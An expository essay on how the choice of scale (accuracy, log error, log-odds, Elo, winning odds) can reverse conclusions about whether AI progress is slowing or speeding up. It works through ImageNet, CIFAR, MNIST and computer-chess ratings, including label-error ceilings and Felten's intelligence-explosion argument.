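# Cases in which changing the scale reversed a conclusion about the pace of AI progress

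## How a change of scale can reverse a trend

Researchers usually judge the pace of AI progress by testing systems on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, and plotting the results against time. An upward bend in the line suggests acceleration, and a downward bend suggests a slowdown. But the bend also depends on the unit of the vertical axis. The same results can bend downward when plotted as percentage correct, yet run straight or bend upward when plotted as the logarithm of the error rate. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this "measure-dependence" and treats it as a big problem for tracking AI progress, because there is little discussion or agreement about which measure is the natural one.

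### The scales

Accuracy is the share of test questions that a system answers correctly, and the error rate is one minus that share. Few tests use the whole range from 0 to 100%. The chance level is the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% on a test with four options per question. The ceiling is the highest score possible in practice, which can be below 100% even for a perfect system if the answer key contains errors. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many benchmarks on one numerical scale, mentions both limits.

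A test is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks were saturated. They use "stagnation" for a test on which the top systems score alike but well below the maximum, so that a better system could still score higher.

Log error is the negative logarithm of the error rate. It rises by the same amount each time the error rate halves, whether from 50% to 25% or from 2% to 1%. With base-10 logarithms, it equals the number of what Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, call nines of reliability, so 90% accuracy is one nine and 99% is two. The blogger srconstantin (2017), in *more on progress in image recognition*, gave the usual reason for preferring log error, which is that accuracy has to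 flatten out near 100% however fast the remaining errors disappear, while log error rises in a straight line if errors shrink by a constant proportion each year.

Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so 75% accuracy means odds of 3 to 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, ln(p/(1−p)) for an accuracy of p. They are zero at 50% and symmetrical around it, so 20% and 80% become −1.39 and +1.39. *Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023) fitted trends to benchmark results after converting error rates to log-odds. It tried no other conversion, to avoid overfitting the data, so it does not show that log-odds are the best choice.

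The same step in log-odds adds more points to a score in the middle of the range than near either end. For a fitted curve, *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) calculates the rate of gain in score by multiplying the rate of gain in log-odds by p(1−p), where p is accuracy. That factor is 0.25 at 50% accuracy and 0.0475 at 95%, so a system improving steadily in log-odds gains about five times as many points a year at 50% as at 95%.

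A rating applies the same idea to contests. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, and a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%. In a comment on *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Toby Ord compares the odds behind such ratings to a lottery in which each player puts a number of tickets into a hat and a single draw decides the winner. A player's Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of their number of tickets, plus a constant.

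The opponent can be a test. On this view, as the Effective Altruism Forum essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out, a model that scores 50% has even odds against the benchmark and one that scores 33% has odds of 1 to 2, so the first is twice as strong. Against a fixed test, log-odds and Elo differ only in their unit, one unit of log-odds being about 174 Elo points. (Item response theory, which estimates ability and question difficulty together, uses much the same equation.)

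A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The main source of such figures is *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve for each agent that relates its probability of success to the human time. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, about 2 hours and 17 minutes for an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) stresses that the result is a statistical estimate, not a direct measurement of a physical quantity. A horizon has no upper limit in principle, but the available tasks limit what METR can measure. In May 2026 it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable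 with its current set.

### Two series on three scales

Suppose that four systems, released a year apart, score 50, 75, 87.5 and 93.75% on one test. Four others, also a year apart, score 1, 2, 4 and 8% on a much harder one. The yearly gains are:

| Scale | Gains between 50, 75, 87.5 and 93.75% | Gains between 1, 2, 4 and 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, in percentage points | 25, 12.5, 6.25 | 1, 2, 4 |
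| Log-odds | 1.10, 0.85, 0.76 | 0.70, 0.71, 0.74 |
| Log error | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 | 0.010, 0.021, 0.043 |

On the easier test, progress slows sharply in points, slows mildly in log-odds and stays constant in log error. The error rate halves every year, so log error falls by the same amount each year. The odds go from 1 to 3 to 7 to 15, multiplying by 3, then 2.33, then 2.14, so the log-odds gains shrink.

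On the harder test, by contrast, accuracy doubles every year, so the gains in points double too, and the gains in log error slightly more than double. Log error does not straighten this series because −ln(1−p) is almost equal to p when accuracy, p, is very low. Log-odds nearly straighten it because, at such low accuracy, they are close to the logarithm of accuracy, which rises by the same amount with each doubling. An observer could report explosive growth from the first row of the table and steady progress from the second.

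Neither series fully reverses from slowing to speeding up, but a series of ordinary scores can. If scores rise from 80 to 88 to 94%, the gains are 8 and then 6 points. Log error falls by 0.51 and then 0.69, and log-odds rise by 0.61 and then 0.76, so progress slows in accuracy but accelerates on both of the other scales. The opposite can happen at lower scores. If scores rise from 10 to 20 to 32%, the gains are 10 and then 12 points, while the gains in log-odds fall from 0.81 to 0.63.

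### The curvature rule

A little calculus gives the condition for a flip. Let p(t) be accuracy at time t, and suppose that it is rising. Let y = g(p(t)) be the same accuracy on another scale, where g is some increasing function. The speed of progress on the new scale is y' = g'(p)p'. Differentiating once more gives

y'' = g'(p)p'' + g''(p)(p')².

The first term is the bend that was already in the accuracy curve. The second is a bend that the new scale adds, and it grows with the square of the speed at which accuracy is rising. Progress speeds up on the new scale when the sum is positive. Dividing through by g'(p)(p')², which is itself positive, turns that into

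−p''/(p')² < g''(p)/g'(p).

The left side measures how sharply the growth in accuracy is slowing relative to its speed. It comes from the data alone and has the same value whether time is measured in months or years. The right side is a threshold that depends only on the scale and the level of accuracy. A slowdown in accuracy becomes a speed-up on the new scale if the left side is below the threshold, and a straight line if the two sides are equal.

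For log error, g(p) = −ln(1−p), and the threshold is 1/(1−p). For log-odds it is (2p−1)/(p(1−p)), which is the same as 1/(1−p) − 1/p.

| Accuracy | Threshold for log error | Threshold for log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | −8.9 |
| 25% | 1.3 | −2.7 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0 |
| 75% | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 8.9 |
| 95% | 20.0 | 18.9 |

When the error rate halves every year, the braking is 1/(1−p) at every accuracy p. This equals the threshold for log error, so the trend is a straight line on that scale. It is above the threshold for log-odds, so the trend shows a mild slowdown there.

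The threshold for log error is always positive, so moving from accuracy to log error can turn a slowdown into a speed-up but never the reverse. Log error therefore cannot reveal a slowdown that accuracy had hidden.

Switching to log-odds can turn a slowdown into a speed-up above 50%, but below 50%, where the threshold is negative, it can only turn a speed-up into a slowdown. At exactly 50%, the switch doesn't change whether a trend is speeding up or slowing down. The log-odds threshold is 1/p lower than the log-error threshold at every level, so any trend that accelerates in log-odds also accelerates in log error.

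Steady progress in log-odds therefore produces an S-curve in accuracy. Someone who looks at the lower half of the curve will report acceleration, and someone who looks at the upper half a few years later will report a slowdown, even though the log-odds trend has not changed.

Chance levels and ceilings move these thresholds. On a four-option test, an analyst may subtract the 25% expected from guessing and rescale the rest to run from 0 to 100%. This moves the midpoint for log-odds from 50% to 62.5% raw accuracy. The shape of a log-error curve does not change, because the correction multiplies every error rate by the same constant. A ceiling matters more for log error. If mistakes in the answer key limit scores to 97%, a system that goes from 5% errors to 4% has halved its avoidable errors, from 2% to 1%. On the log-error scale, that gain is 0.69 measured from the ceiling but 0.22 measured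 from 100%.

### What every change of scale preserves

The psychologist Stevens distinguished ordinal scales from interval scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, only the ranking carries information, so any transformation that preserves the order gives an equally good scale. On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts of the thing measured. The only permitted changes are a new unit and a new zero, as in the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, because these keep equal gaps equal. Claims that progress is slowing or speeding up compare gaps, so they need an interval scale.

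Order-preserving transformations can change the shape of a trend. In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, a post on a Princeton University blog, the computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out that exponentiating any measure that grows linearly produces one that grows exponentially, and taking logarithms makes it linear again.

Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse on measurement*, describe the same difficulty in research on memory. In their illustration, people who studied a word list under a weaker regimen lose 0.30 in recall rate between a short and a long delay, while people who studied under a stronger one lose 0.16. Recall rates fell faster in the first group, but memory strength may not have, since a curved relation between strength and recall could produce these figures from equal losses of strength. Pedersen and colleagues call a statement meaningful only if it stays true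 on every scale that suits the attribute. By that test, "accuracy rose by fewer points this year" is a sound statement about accuracy. To conclude that AI progress slowed, one would also need a reason to think that points of accuracy represent equal amounts of progress.

Every transformation of this kind preserves the order of scores, so a rise cannot become a fall. Equal scores stay equal, so a strict plateau stays flat. In the formula, p' and p'' are both zero along such a plateau, so y' and y'' are zero as well. A change of scale can therefore affect only a claim that gains have become smaller or larger.

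The same limit holds for comparisons between systems. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* states that a suitable transformation can remove a difference between two trends if their lines do not cross, but not if the lines cross and their order changes. Rescaling can therefore change whether a weaker model seems to be catching up with a stronger one, but not whether it has overtaken it. For the long run, Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap between models trained on small budgets and models trained on fast-growing ones must eventually close on any measure with an upper bound, but may persist on a closely related measure without one.

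Logarithmic scales magnify noise as well as progress near the top of a test's range, so scores that are flat apart from chance variation can look like a real climb. On a test of 1,000 questions, a system with 94% accuracy has a standard error of about 0.75 points from the sampling of questions alone. A rise from 94% to 94.5% is well within that error, but in log error it is a gain of 0.087, as large as a rise from 50% to a little over 54%.

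### What counts as a reversal

A change of scale reverses a conclusion when it changes whether the same results show progress slowing, holding steady or speeding up. The results must come from the same systems on the same test at the same dates. A change from slowing to steady counts as a reversal, because the claim of a slowdown no longer holds, but a change from a sharp slowdown to a mild one does not.

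People who change the scale often change something else at the same time, such as the test or the set of systems. METR's current horizons are based on a larger set of tasks than its original ones, so if a trend differs between the two versions, the cause may be the tasks and not the unit. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) shows that the rise from 32% to 88% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models reflects both better models and much more computing power. The high-compute version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much computing power per task as the low-compute version of o1.

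Time horizons are a borderline case. METR calculates them from the same successes and failures as an accuracy score, but by fitting a curve, and two agents with equal accuracy can have different horizons if one fails more short tasks and the other fails more long ones. Switching from accuracy to horizons is a pure change of scale only to the extent that both measures rank the systems in the same order.

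Changing the horizontal axis can alter the shape of a trend as easily as changing the vertical one. If the systems that scored 50, 75, 87.5 and 93.75% had come out at months 0, 12, 18 and 21 instead of a year apart, accuracy would have risen by a steady 2.08 points a month, forming a straight line on the same scale that showed the sharpest slowdown. Replacing dates with computing power has a similar effect, and Forethought warns about charts that put compute on a logarithmic axis. A straight line on such a chart means that each further gain of the same size requires multiplying compute by the same factor.

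## ImageNet: slowing in accuracy, steady in log error

ImageNet is a public collection of more than 14 million photographs, sorted by what they show. Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators created it in 2009, according to AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019). From 2010 to 2017, an annual contest used part of it to compare image-recognition programs. In the contest's main task, each photograph had one official label, drawn from 1,000 kinds of object, and a program had five guesses at it. A program's top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of its five guesses matched the label.

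In January 2017 Sarah Constantin, the blogger behind srconstantin, surveyed what deep learning had done for AI and included a plot of ImageNet accuracy. In the plot, accuracy rose sharply in 2012 and then levelled off. Constantin concluded that improvements were flattening out as programs reached or passed human accuracy, and suggested that the curve might be S-shaped and the problem nearly solved.

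In a second post in February, Constantin withdrew the claim of a slowdown, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and plotted log error instead. On that scale, the ImageNet results from 2010 to 2016 improved in a roughly straight line, apart from a jump in 2012. Constantin compared this trend with the steady rise in the ratings of chess and go programs. The suggestion of an S-curve did not need correcting, because an S-curve in accuracy is compatible with steady progress in log-odds.

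### The contest year by year

The case can be reconstructed from the organisers' results. The errors up to 2014 come from their account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), and the rest from ImageNet's 2015, 2016 and 2017 results. All the entries were trained only on the contest's training data.

| Year | Winning team | Top-5 error | Gain in points | Gain in log error | Gain in log-odds |
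|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | | | |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | 2.4 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 2012 | SuperVision | 16.42% | 9.4 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.74% | 4.7 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.66% | 5.1 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| 2015 | MSRA | 3.57% | 3.1 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2017 | WMW | 2.25% | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

The largest improvement in percentage points, by a wide margin over any later year, came in 2012, when SuperVision, a team from the University of Toronto, entered the neural network now known as AlexNet. In log error and in log-odds, the largest improvement came in 2015, when a team from Microsoft Research won. An observer at the end of 2015 could therefore have reported that progress had been slowing for three years, using points, or that it was the fastest yet, using log error or log-odds.

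After 2015 the gains shrank on all three scales. The winning error fell by an average of 4.3 points a year between 2012 and 2015, and by less than 0.7 points a year over the next two years. Even on the scale Constantin preferred, log error, the yearly gain fell by more than half, from 0.51 to 0.23. Chance does not explain the drop, because the gains of 2016 and 2017 are more than twice the margin of about a quarter of a point that the organisers gave for the 2014 winner's error at 99.9% confidence.

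The decline in log error was thus steady over the whole period but not from year to year. The error rate fell by an average of 30% a year from 2010 to 2017, but the yearly drop ranged from 9% to 46%. A straight line accounts for 98% of the variation in log error across the eight contests, against 92% for accuracy. For the seven contests Constantin had data for, the figures are 97% and 95%, too close to decide between the scales. The case for log error in early 2017 therefore rested mostly on the argument about accuracy's upper limit.

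The first two steps are also less comparable than the others, because the organisers changed the object categories between 2010 and 2011 and again between 2011 and 2012. The largest gain in points coincided with one of these changes. The organisers still considered the results comparable because the number of categories and the amount of data had stayed the same, but the dataset was unchanged only from 2012 onward.

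By the last contest, the organisers themselves were reporting progress in proportions. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*, the overview slides by Park, Liu and colleagues (2017), marked the last two drops in the error rate as reductions of 16.7% and 23.3%. (The unrounded errors give 16.1% and 24.7%.) The same two drops are barely visible in percentage points on the slides' chart.

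### A third scale, and a second task

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* used three scales to measure how far ahead of schedule the 2012 result came, and each gave a different answer. The best error rate had fallen by 2.4 percentage points the year before, and AlexNet cut it by 9.4, about four years' progress in one year, which put it three years ahead of the earlier pace. It was four years ahead in log error and six years ahead in the reciprocal of the error rate. AI Impacts thought the last two scales were more plausible because going from 50% to 49% error should be easier than halving a 2% error rate. It also called the shape of the earlier trend entirely ambiguous, since there were only two earlier contests to judge it by.

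The reciprocal of the error rate is the average number of photographs a program classifies per mistake. For the winners of 2012, 2015 and 2017, it was 6.1, 28.0 and 44.4. It rose by 7.3 a year before 2015 and 8.2 a year afterward, so progress sped up on this scale while it slowed on the others. Someone who switched from accuracy to log error because accuracy compresses late gains would need a further reason to prefer log error to the reciprocal.

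The localisation task, in which a program also had to draw a box around the object, shows a cleaner reversal than the main task. According to the results that Park and colleagues charted, the winning error fell from 34% in 2012 to 25% in 2014, 9% in 2015 and 6.2% in 2017. On both scales, 2015 was by far the best year. Leaving out that year's drop, progress in accuracy slowed markedly, from more than 4 points a year before 2015 to 1.4 a year after, while progress in log error sped up slightly, from about 0.15 a year to 0.19.

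### The other image datasets

Constantin's second post also graphed log error for six image datasets, using dates and scores from a crowdsourced list. All trended upward, except possibly MNIST (handwritten digits). Constantin judged some of the lines clearly straight.

*Classification datasets results*, a crowdsourced list from the same period, gives the record results on several such datasets. The best example of a reversal is CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour pictures in ten categories. The lowest error listed was 20% for 2011, 9.3% for 2013 and 3.5% for 2015. Accuracy rose by 5.3 points a year over the first two years and 2.9 over the next two, while the yearly fall in log error grew from 0.38 to 0.49. Progress therefore slowed in accuracy but accelerated in log error, which goes further than Constantin's claim.

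Progress on the other datasets was less steady. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, accuracy jumped from 63.2% to 75.7% in 2014 and gained only 0.02 points in 2015. On SVHN, a set of house numbers from street photographs, the best error dropped from 4.9% in 2012 to 1.94% in 2013, but had only reached 1.69% by 2016. The gain in log error was 0.93 in the first year and less than 0.14 over the next three. The list gives human error on SVHN as about 2%, so progress slowed at roughly human level. A trend can rise throughout, as Constantin reported, while its gains in log error shrink.

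Accuracy on MNIST had been close to its maximum for much longer. In the first post, Constantin gave error rates of 0.7 to 0.8% for the best programs of 1998 and 0.4% five years later. The list has the record at 0.40% in 2003 and 0.21% in 2013, with no improvement in the next three years. Log error therefore fell by at least 0.11 a year from 1998 to 2003, by 0.06 a year from 2003 to 2013, and not at all in the three years after that. Constantin's first post put the second halving at 20 years, but by the list's dates it took about ten.

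At this level, a few images decide the result. The MNIST test has 10,000 digits, so a drop in error from 0.23% to 0.21% means 21 mistakes instead of 23. In log error, those two digits count as a gain of 0.09, as much as the whole improvement in the 2011 ImageNet contest, where the improvement covered thousands of photographs.

### Top-1 accuracy from 2012 to the latest record

After the contest ended in 2017, researchers kept reporting ImageNet scores. They now usually report top-1 accuracy, which allows one guess per photograph and leaves more room for improvement. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) lists top-1 scores rising from 56.4% for AlexNet to 78.2% for ResNet-152 (2015) and 88.4% for Noisy Student (2019). CodeSOTA's *Image Classification* leaderboard gives the record as 91%, by CoCa, a Google model from 2022.

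| Period | Accuracy | Points a year | Log error a year | Log-odds a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2015 | 56.4% to 78.2% | 7.3 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| 2015–2019 | 78.2% to 88.4% | 2.5 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 2019–2022 | 88.4% to 91.0% | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Changing the scale makes the slowdown on ImageNet look smaller but does not remove it. Between the first period and the last, the pace fell by a factor of eight in points and by a factor of more than three in log-odds. Photographs per mistake, the scale most favourable to late gains, rose by 1.0 a year from 2015 to 2019 and by 0.8 a year from 2019 to 2022. The listed record has not changed on any scale since 2022. Progress slowed even though the later models Noisy Student and CoCa had the advantage of training on large collections of outside images as well as on ImageNet.

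Top-1 and top-5 scores also give different rates of progress for the early years. From 2012 to 2015, log error improved by 0.51 a year in the contest winners' top-5 scores and by 0.23 a year in top-1 scores. Part of the difference arises because the winners usually combined several networks. But the number of guesses allowed also affects the rate, even in log error, because a program can eliminate most of its top-5 errors while still often ranking a wrong answer first.

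The flat record is weak evidence about the most capable AI systems, because their developers no longer compete for it. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model, on the photographs that contain an object from the 1,000 categories. The model matched the official label on 72.5% of them, a lower share than specialised image classifiers achieved a decade earlier. Some of the stagnation since 2022 may therefore reflect a loss of interest in the test.

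### Wrong labels as a ceiling

Another reason for the flattening is that many of the official labels are wrong. To build ImageNet, its creators searched the internet for pictures of each category and asked people whether each picture matched. A photograph of a school bus could be labeled "passenger car" because nobody was offered the better label, and a photograph of a desk with a monitor, keyboard and mouse got only one of those labels.

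Beyer and colleagues relabelled the 50,000 photographs of the validation set, which researchers use for reporting scores. They used a group of models to propose labels and kept the original label wherever all the models agreed with it. For the remaining 24,889 photographs, five people judged each proposal. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs. They left out the other 3,163, which ended up with no label. The original labels were right only 90.02% of the time when checked against the new ones, and several recent models did better.

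Volkov and colleagues relabelled the photographs from scratch, using seven trained annotators who studied each category and drew boxes around the objects. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, including the labels on the 3.8% of photographs that showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of the photographs showed objects from more than one category, compared with 11.0% to 21.6% in four earlier relabelling studies. Volkov and colleagues attribute the difference to their more exhaustive labelling. Their annotators at first marked every object they could find, but stopped when it became clear that the results depended on how hard each person looked.

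If 12% of the labels are wrong, an observer who always named something really in the picture could score at most about 88%. The record is nevertheless 91%, because models learn from training photographs with the same kinds of mistakes and pick up patterns in the labelling as well as the objects. Beyer and colleagues found an example in the category "desktop computer". Most of those photographs also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so a program that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the official one about 30% of the time. Noisy Student matched it 71% of the time.

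The scores that Volkov and colleagues report for EVA-02, a strong image classifier, support the same conclusion. EVA-02 matched about 43,940 of the original labels on photographs with a valid object. At most 42,570 of those labels were right, so EVA-02 must have reproduced at least 1,370 or so of the 4,150 wrong ones, about a third. The 2017 contest winner may also have reproduced wrong labels. Its error was only 2.25%, but if the contest's test photographs resemble the validation set, 3.8% of them show none of the 1,000 categories.

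The ceiling for a real program is therefore between 91% and 100%, but nobody knows where in that range. The gains in percentage points are the same wherever it is, but the trend in log error depends on its position. The table below shows the yearly gains in top-1 log error, recalculated by counting as error only the gap between accuracy and an assumed ceiling.

| Assumed ceiling | 2012–2015 | 2015–2019 | 2019–2022 |
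|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 95% | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 92% | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

Progress slows if the ceiling is 95%, though more gently than before, but speeds up if it is 92%. The gain from 88.4% to 91% removes 23% of all the errors left in 2019 if the ceiling is 100%, but 72% of the avoidable ones if it is 92%. Changing the assumed share of bad labels by three percentage points is therefore enough to turn a slowdown into an acceleration. Language tests such as MMLU have the same problem because their answer keys also contain errors.

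The slowdown is sharper on the improved labels from Beyer and colleagues. All the models score higher on these labels, with AlexNet at 62.9%, ResNet-152 at 84.8% and Noisy Student at 90.6%. Log error fell by 0.30 a year in 2012–2015 and by only 0.12 a year in 2015–2019, compared with 0.23 and 0.16 on the original labels. Beyer and colleagues found the same pattern across their whole set of models. Each extra point on the original labels came with 0.86 points on the new ones in the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 in the stronger half. They concluded that part of the recent progress came from exploiting biases in the original labels.

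One pair of models shows how a log scale magnifies this. Noisy Student beats BiT-L, another model from 2019, by 0.83 points on the original labels but by only 0.01 on the new ones. The 0.83-point lead looks small on an accuracy chart, but in log error it is 0.07, most of a year's progress at the pace of 2019–2022. The new labels do not supply a true ceiling either, because the raters often could not tell similar animal species apart. Unlike a change of scale, new labels can also change the ranking of models. In tests by Volkov and colleagues, the classifier EffNetV2 led SigLIP2-g on the old labels and trailed it on the new ones.

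### Returns to computing power

Constantin also reasoned from the straight lines that if computing power grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, while log error improves steadily, then returns to computing power are constant. The second post therefore described the returns to extra processors and training data as roughly constant over the previous few years. The first post had called the returns in image recognition less than proportional, so the change of scale reversed this conclusion too.

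The inference depends on how fast the computing power behind the winning entries grew, which the plots don't show. Suppose that the natural logarithm of error falls by b a year and that of computing power rises by g a year. Log error then falls by b/g for each unit increase in log computing power. The contest results give b, which averaged 0.36, but not g. The same straight line over time could mean that each doubling of computing power cut errors by about 51%, if computing power doubled every two years, or by about 17%, if it doubled every six months.

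Even the claim that returns were constant requires g to be constant. If teams doubled their computing power one year and quadrupled it the next, two equal gains in log error would mean that the return to each doubling had halved. The number of contest entries also shows that effort varied from year to year. Park and colleagues report that entries rose from 35 in 2010 to 172 in 2016 and then fell to 115.

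The cost of reaching a given accuracy can change much faster than the record accuracy. AI Index reports that in October 2017, training a network to 93% top-5 accuracy on rented machines took over 13 days and cost more than $2,323. By September 2018, another team had done it for slightly over $12. Part of that drop came from specialised hardware, and the first run may have been inefficient, but a chart of record scores does not show this nearly 200-fold fall in cost. Better methods and cheaper computing can therefore keep a trend line straight while the return to computing power alone is falling.

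"Constant returns" here means constant returns per doubling of computing power. Each doubling requires adding as much computing power as is already in use, so each additional processor helps less. The blog Zbigatron describes a study that extrapolated the cost of reaching a 5% error rate on ImageNet to be $100 billion. That figure is second-hand and assumes no improvement in methods, but it shows that even with steady progress per doubling, the next improvement can cost more than anyone would pay. Testing Constantin's conclusion would require plotting log error against the computing power used for each entry, with the training method held fixed.

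## Computer chess: linear in Elo, exponential in winning odds

Constantin's image results looked like a slowdown until they were plotted on a different scale, where they formed a straight line. In computer chess, the original claim was based on a straight line in Elo ratings, which becomes exponential growth when converted to winning odds.

In January 2018, Ed Felten used chess to question the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines designing better machines leads to runaway growth in intelligence. His post on the Princeton CITP blog showed the Elo ratings of chess programs rising in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years. Playing strength grew only linearly over that period even though computing power grew by about 60% a year and algorithms improved at a similar exponential rate.

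Felten then asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess, so that a machine's intelligence grew at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current intelligence. Over a time T, its intelligence would grow roughly as T log T, barely faster than linearly. Felten thought such diminishing returns were very plausible for machine design, though not certain.

Other records also support a linear trend in Elo. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, perhaps half of it from faster hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which plays programs against one another, and found that the best program's rating rose linearly from 1984 to 2018, apart from a jump in 2008 worth about four years of progress.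 That year the association introduced faster computers, and a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead.

### The same results on an exponential scale

Some readers replied that linear gains in Elo are exponential gains in quality. In a follow-up post for CITP, Felten agreed that mathematics alone cannot settle the matter. Exponentiating every Elo rating gives a second system, which he called ExpElo. Elo predicts results from the difference between two ratings and ExpElo from their ratio, but both give the same predictions.

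A 400-point Elo lead means winning odds of ten to one, so the natural version of ExpElo is 10^(R/400), where R is the Elo rating. A gain of 50 points a year multiplies ExpElo by 10^(50/400), or 1.33, so the odds of beating an opponent who never improves grow by a third each year.

| Time at 50 points a year | Elo gain | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50 | 1.33 |
| 2.4 years | 120 | 2 |
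| 8 years | 400 | 10 |
| 16 years | 800 | 100 |
| 30 years | 1,500 | 5,600 |

On a third scale, the expected score against that opponent, the same progress slows sharply. A program that starts level with the opponent scores 50%, then 91% after eight years and 99% after sixteen, while its Elo rises steadily and its odds grow exponentially.

The exponential scale only partly weakens Felten's wider argument. If hardware and algorithms each improved by 60% a year, the combined inputs grew by a factor of 2.56 a year, while the odds grew by a factor of only 1.33. The odds therefore grew in proportion to the inputs raised to the power 0.31. If Felten's thought experiment uses this relation instead of the logarithm, intelligence grows roughly as T to the power 1.4. That growth accelerates noticeably but is still much slower than exponential growth, which would require a power of 1 instead of 0.31.

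A steeper exponential scale would change that result too. If 100 Elo points counted as a factor of ten, chess strength would have grown by a factor of 3.16 a year, faster than the inputs, and the same thought experiment would end in an explosion. This scale ranks players and predicts results as well as the others do, but its ratios no longer equal winning odds. Grace suggested that forecasts of self-improvement should probably measure outputs on the same scale as inputs. Chess ratings cannot do this, because strength at chess does not produce better chess programs.

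### Whether Elo is the natural scale

Felten preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI. The U.S. Chess Federation also divides players into classes 200 Elo points wide, but because it defined them in Elo points, their even spacing is not independent evidence for the scale. In ExpElo, each class boundary is 3.16 times the one below. The classes would be better evidence if some outside measure, such as the hours of study needed to climb each one, showed that the steps were equal.

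A commenter, Sami Liedes, objected that researchers have only an ordering of players from weaker to stronger, so any number attached to it is arbitrary, and so is that number's rate of growth. Felten replied that this was arguably correct for chess, but that many other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition. That reply is weak, because in the ImageNet results the same falling error rate showed one trend in percentage points and another in log error.

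Liedes's objection goes too far for chess, however, because games also show how often one player beats another. If A has odds of 2 to 1 against B, and B has odds of 3 to 1 against C, the Elo model predicts odds of 6 to 1 for A against C, which a long match could prove wrong. Elo keeps this rule simple by adding differences and ExpElo by multiplying ratios, but most order-preserving transformations would not. Game results can therefore show that two gains of 50 points improve the odds equally, but not that they represent equal amounts of skill.

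Equal Elo gaps correspond only approximately to equal odds. An analysis published by FIDE, the international chess federation, found that higher-rated players had scored far below their Elo expectation in standard games since January 2022, so a given gap in human ratings had come to indicate a smaller advantage than the formula implied.

### The rating of perfect play

Felten expected growth to level off on both scales, because no program can play better than perfectly. The argument starts from a program's error rate, the share of its moves that lead to a worse outcome than the best move would. Suppose a player errs on 1% of moves and makes 50 moves a game. That is an average of one error every two games, so Felten assumed that half of the games contain no error. In those games the player averages 50% even against a perfect opponent. If the player loses all the others, its overall score is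 25%. Under the Elo formula, a 25% score corresponds to a gap of 400 × log10(0.75/0.25), or 191 points, so perfect play can be rated at most about 200 points higher.

Felten's simplification is slightly pessimistic about the player. If errors occur at random, some games contain several, and 0.99^50, or about 60%, contain none. In general, a player with error rate e who makes n moves a game scores at least (1−e)^n/2 against perfect play. For 50-move games, this gives the following limits:

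| Error rate per move | Games without an error | Minimum score against perfect play | Largest gap in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 4% | 559 |
| 2% | 36% | 18% | 261 |
| 1% | 60% | 30% | 145 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 48% | 17 |

Removing the last errors therefore gains very few points. If a program halved its error rate every year, its log error per move would fall steadily forever, but its Elo rating would level off because chess limits how high a rating can go, even though the Elo formula does not.

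Felten took the figure of 3600 for that limit from the computer scientist Kenneth Regan. In *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (2012), Regan used a chess program to estimate how much value players of known rating lose per move, and fitted a straight line: rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error. By this formula, a player who made no errors would be rated 3571. But Regan fitted the line to players rated 2200 to 2700, so the estimate extends it almost 900 points beyond the data.

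Regan also used draws to argue for a limit on ratings. According to *Chess Knightmare and Turing's Dream* (2012), if the world champion Viswanathan Anand could draw two games in a hundred against a perfect player, that player's rating could never rise above 3500. Two draws in a hundred games are a score of 1%, which corresponds to a rating gap of 677 points in the official chess table but 798 on the logistic curve behind the odds above. The choice of curve alone therefore moves the limit from about 3500 to about 3600.

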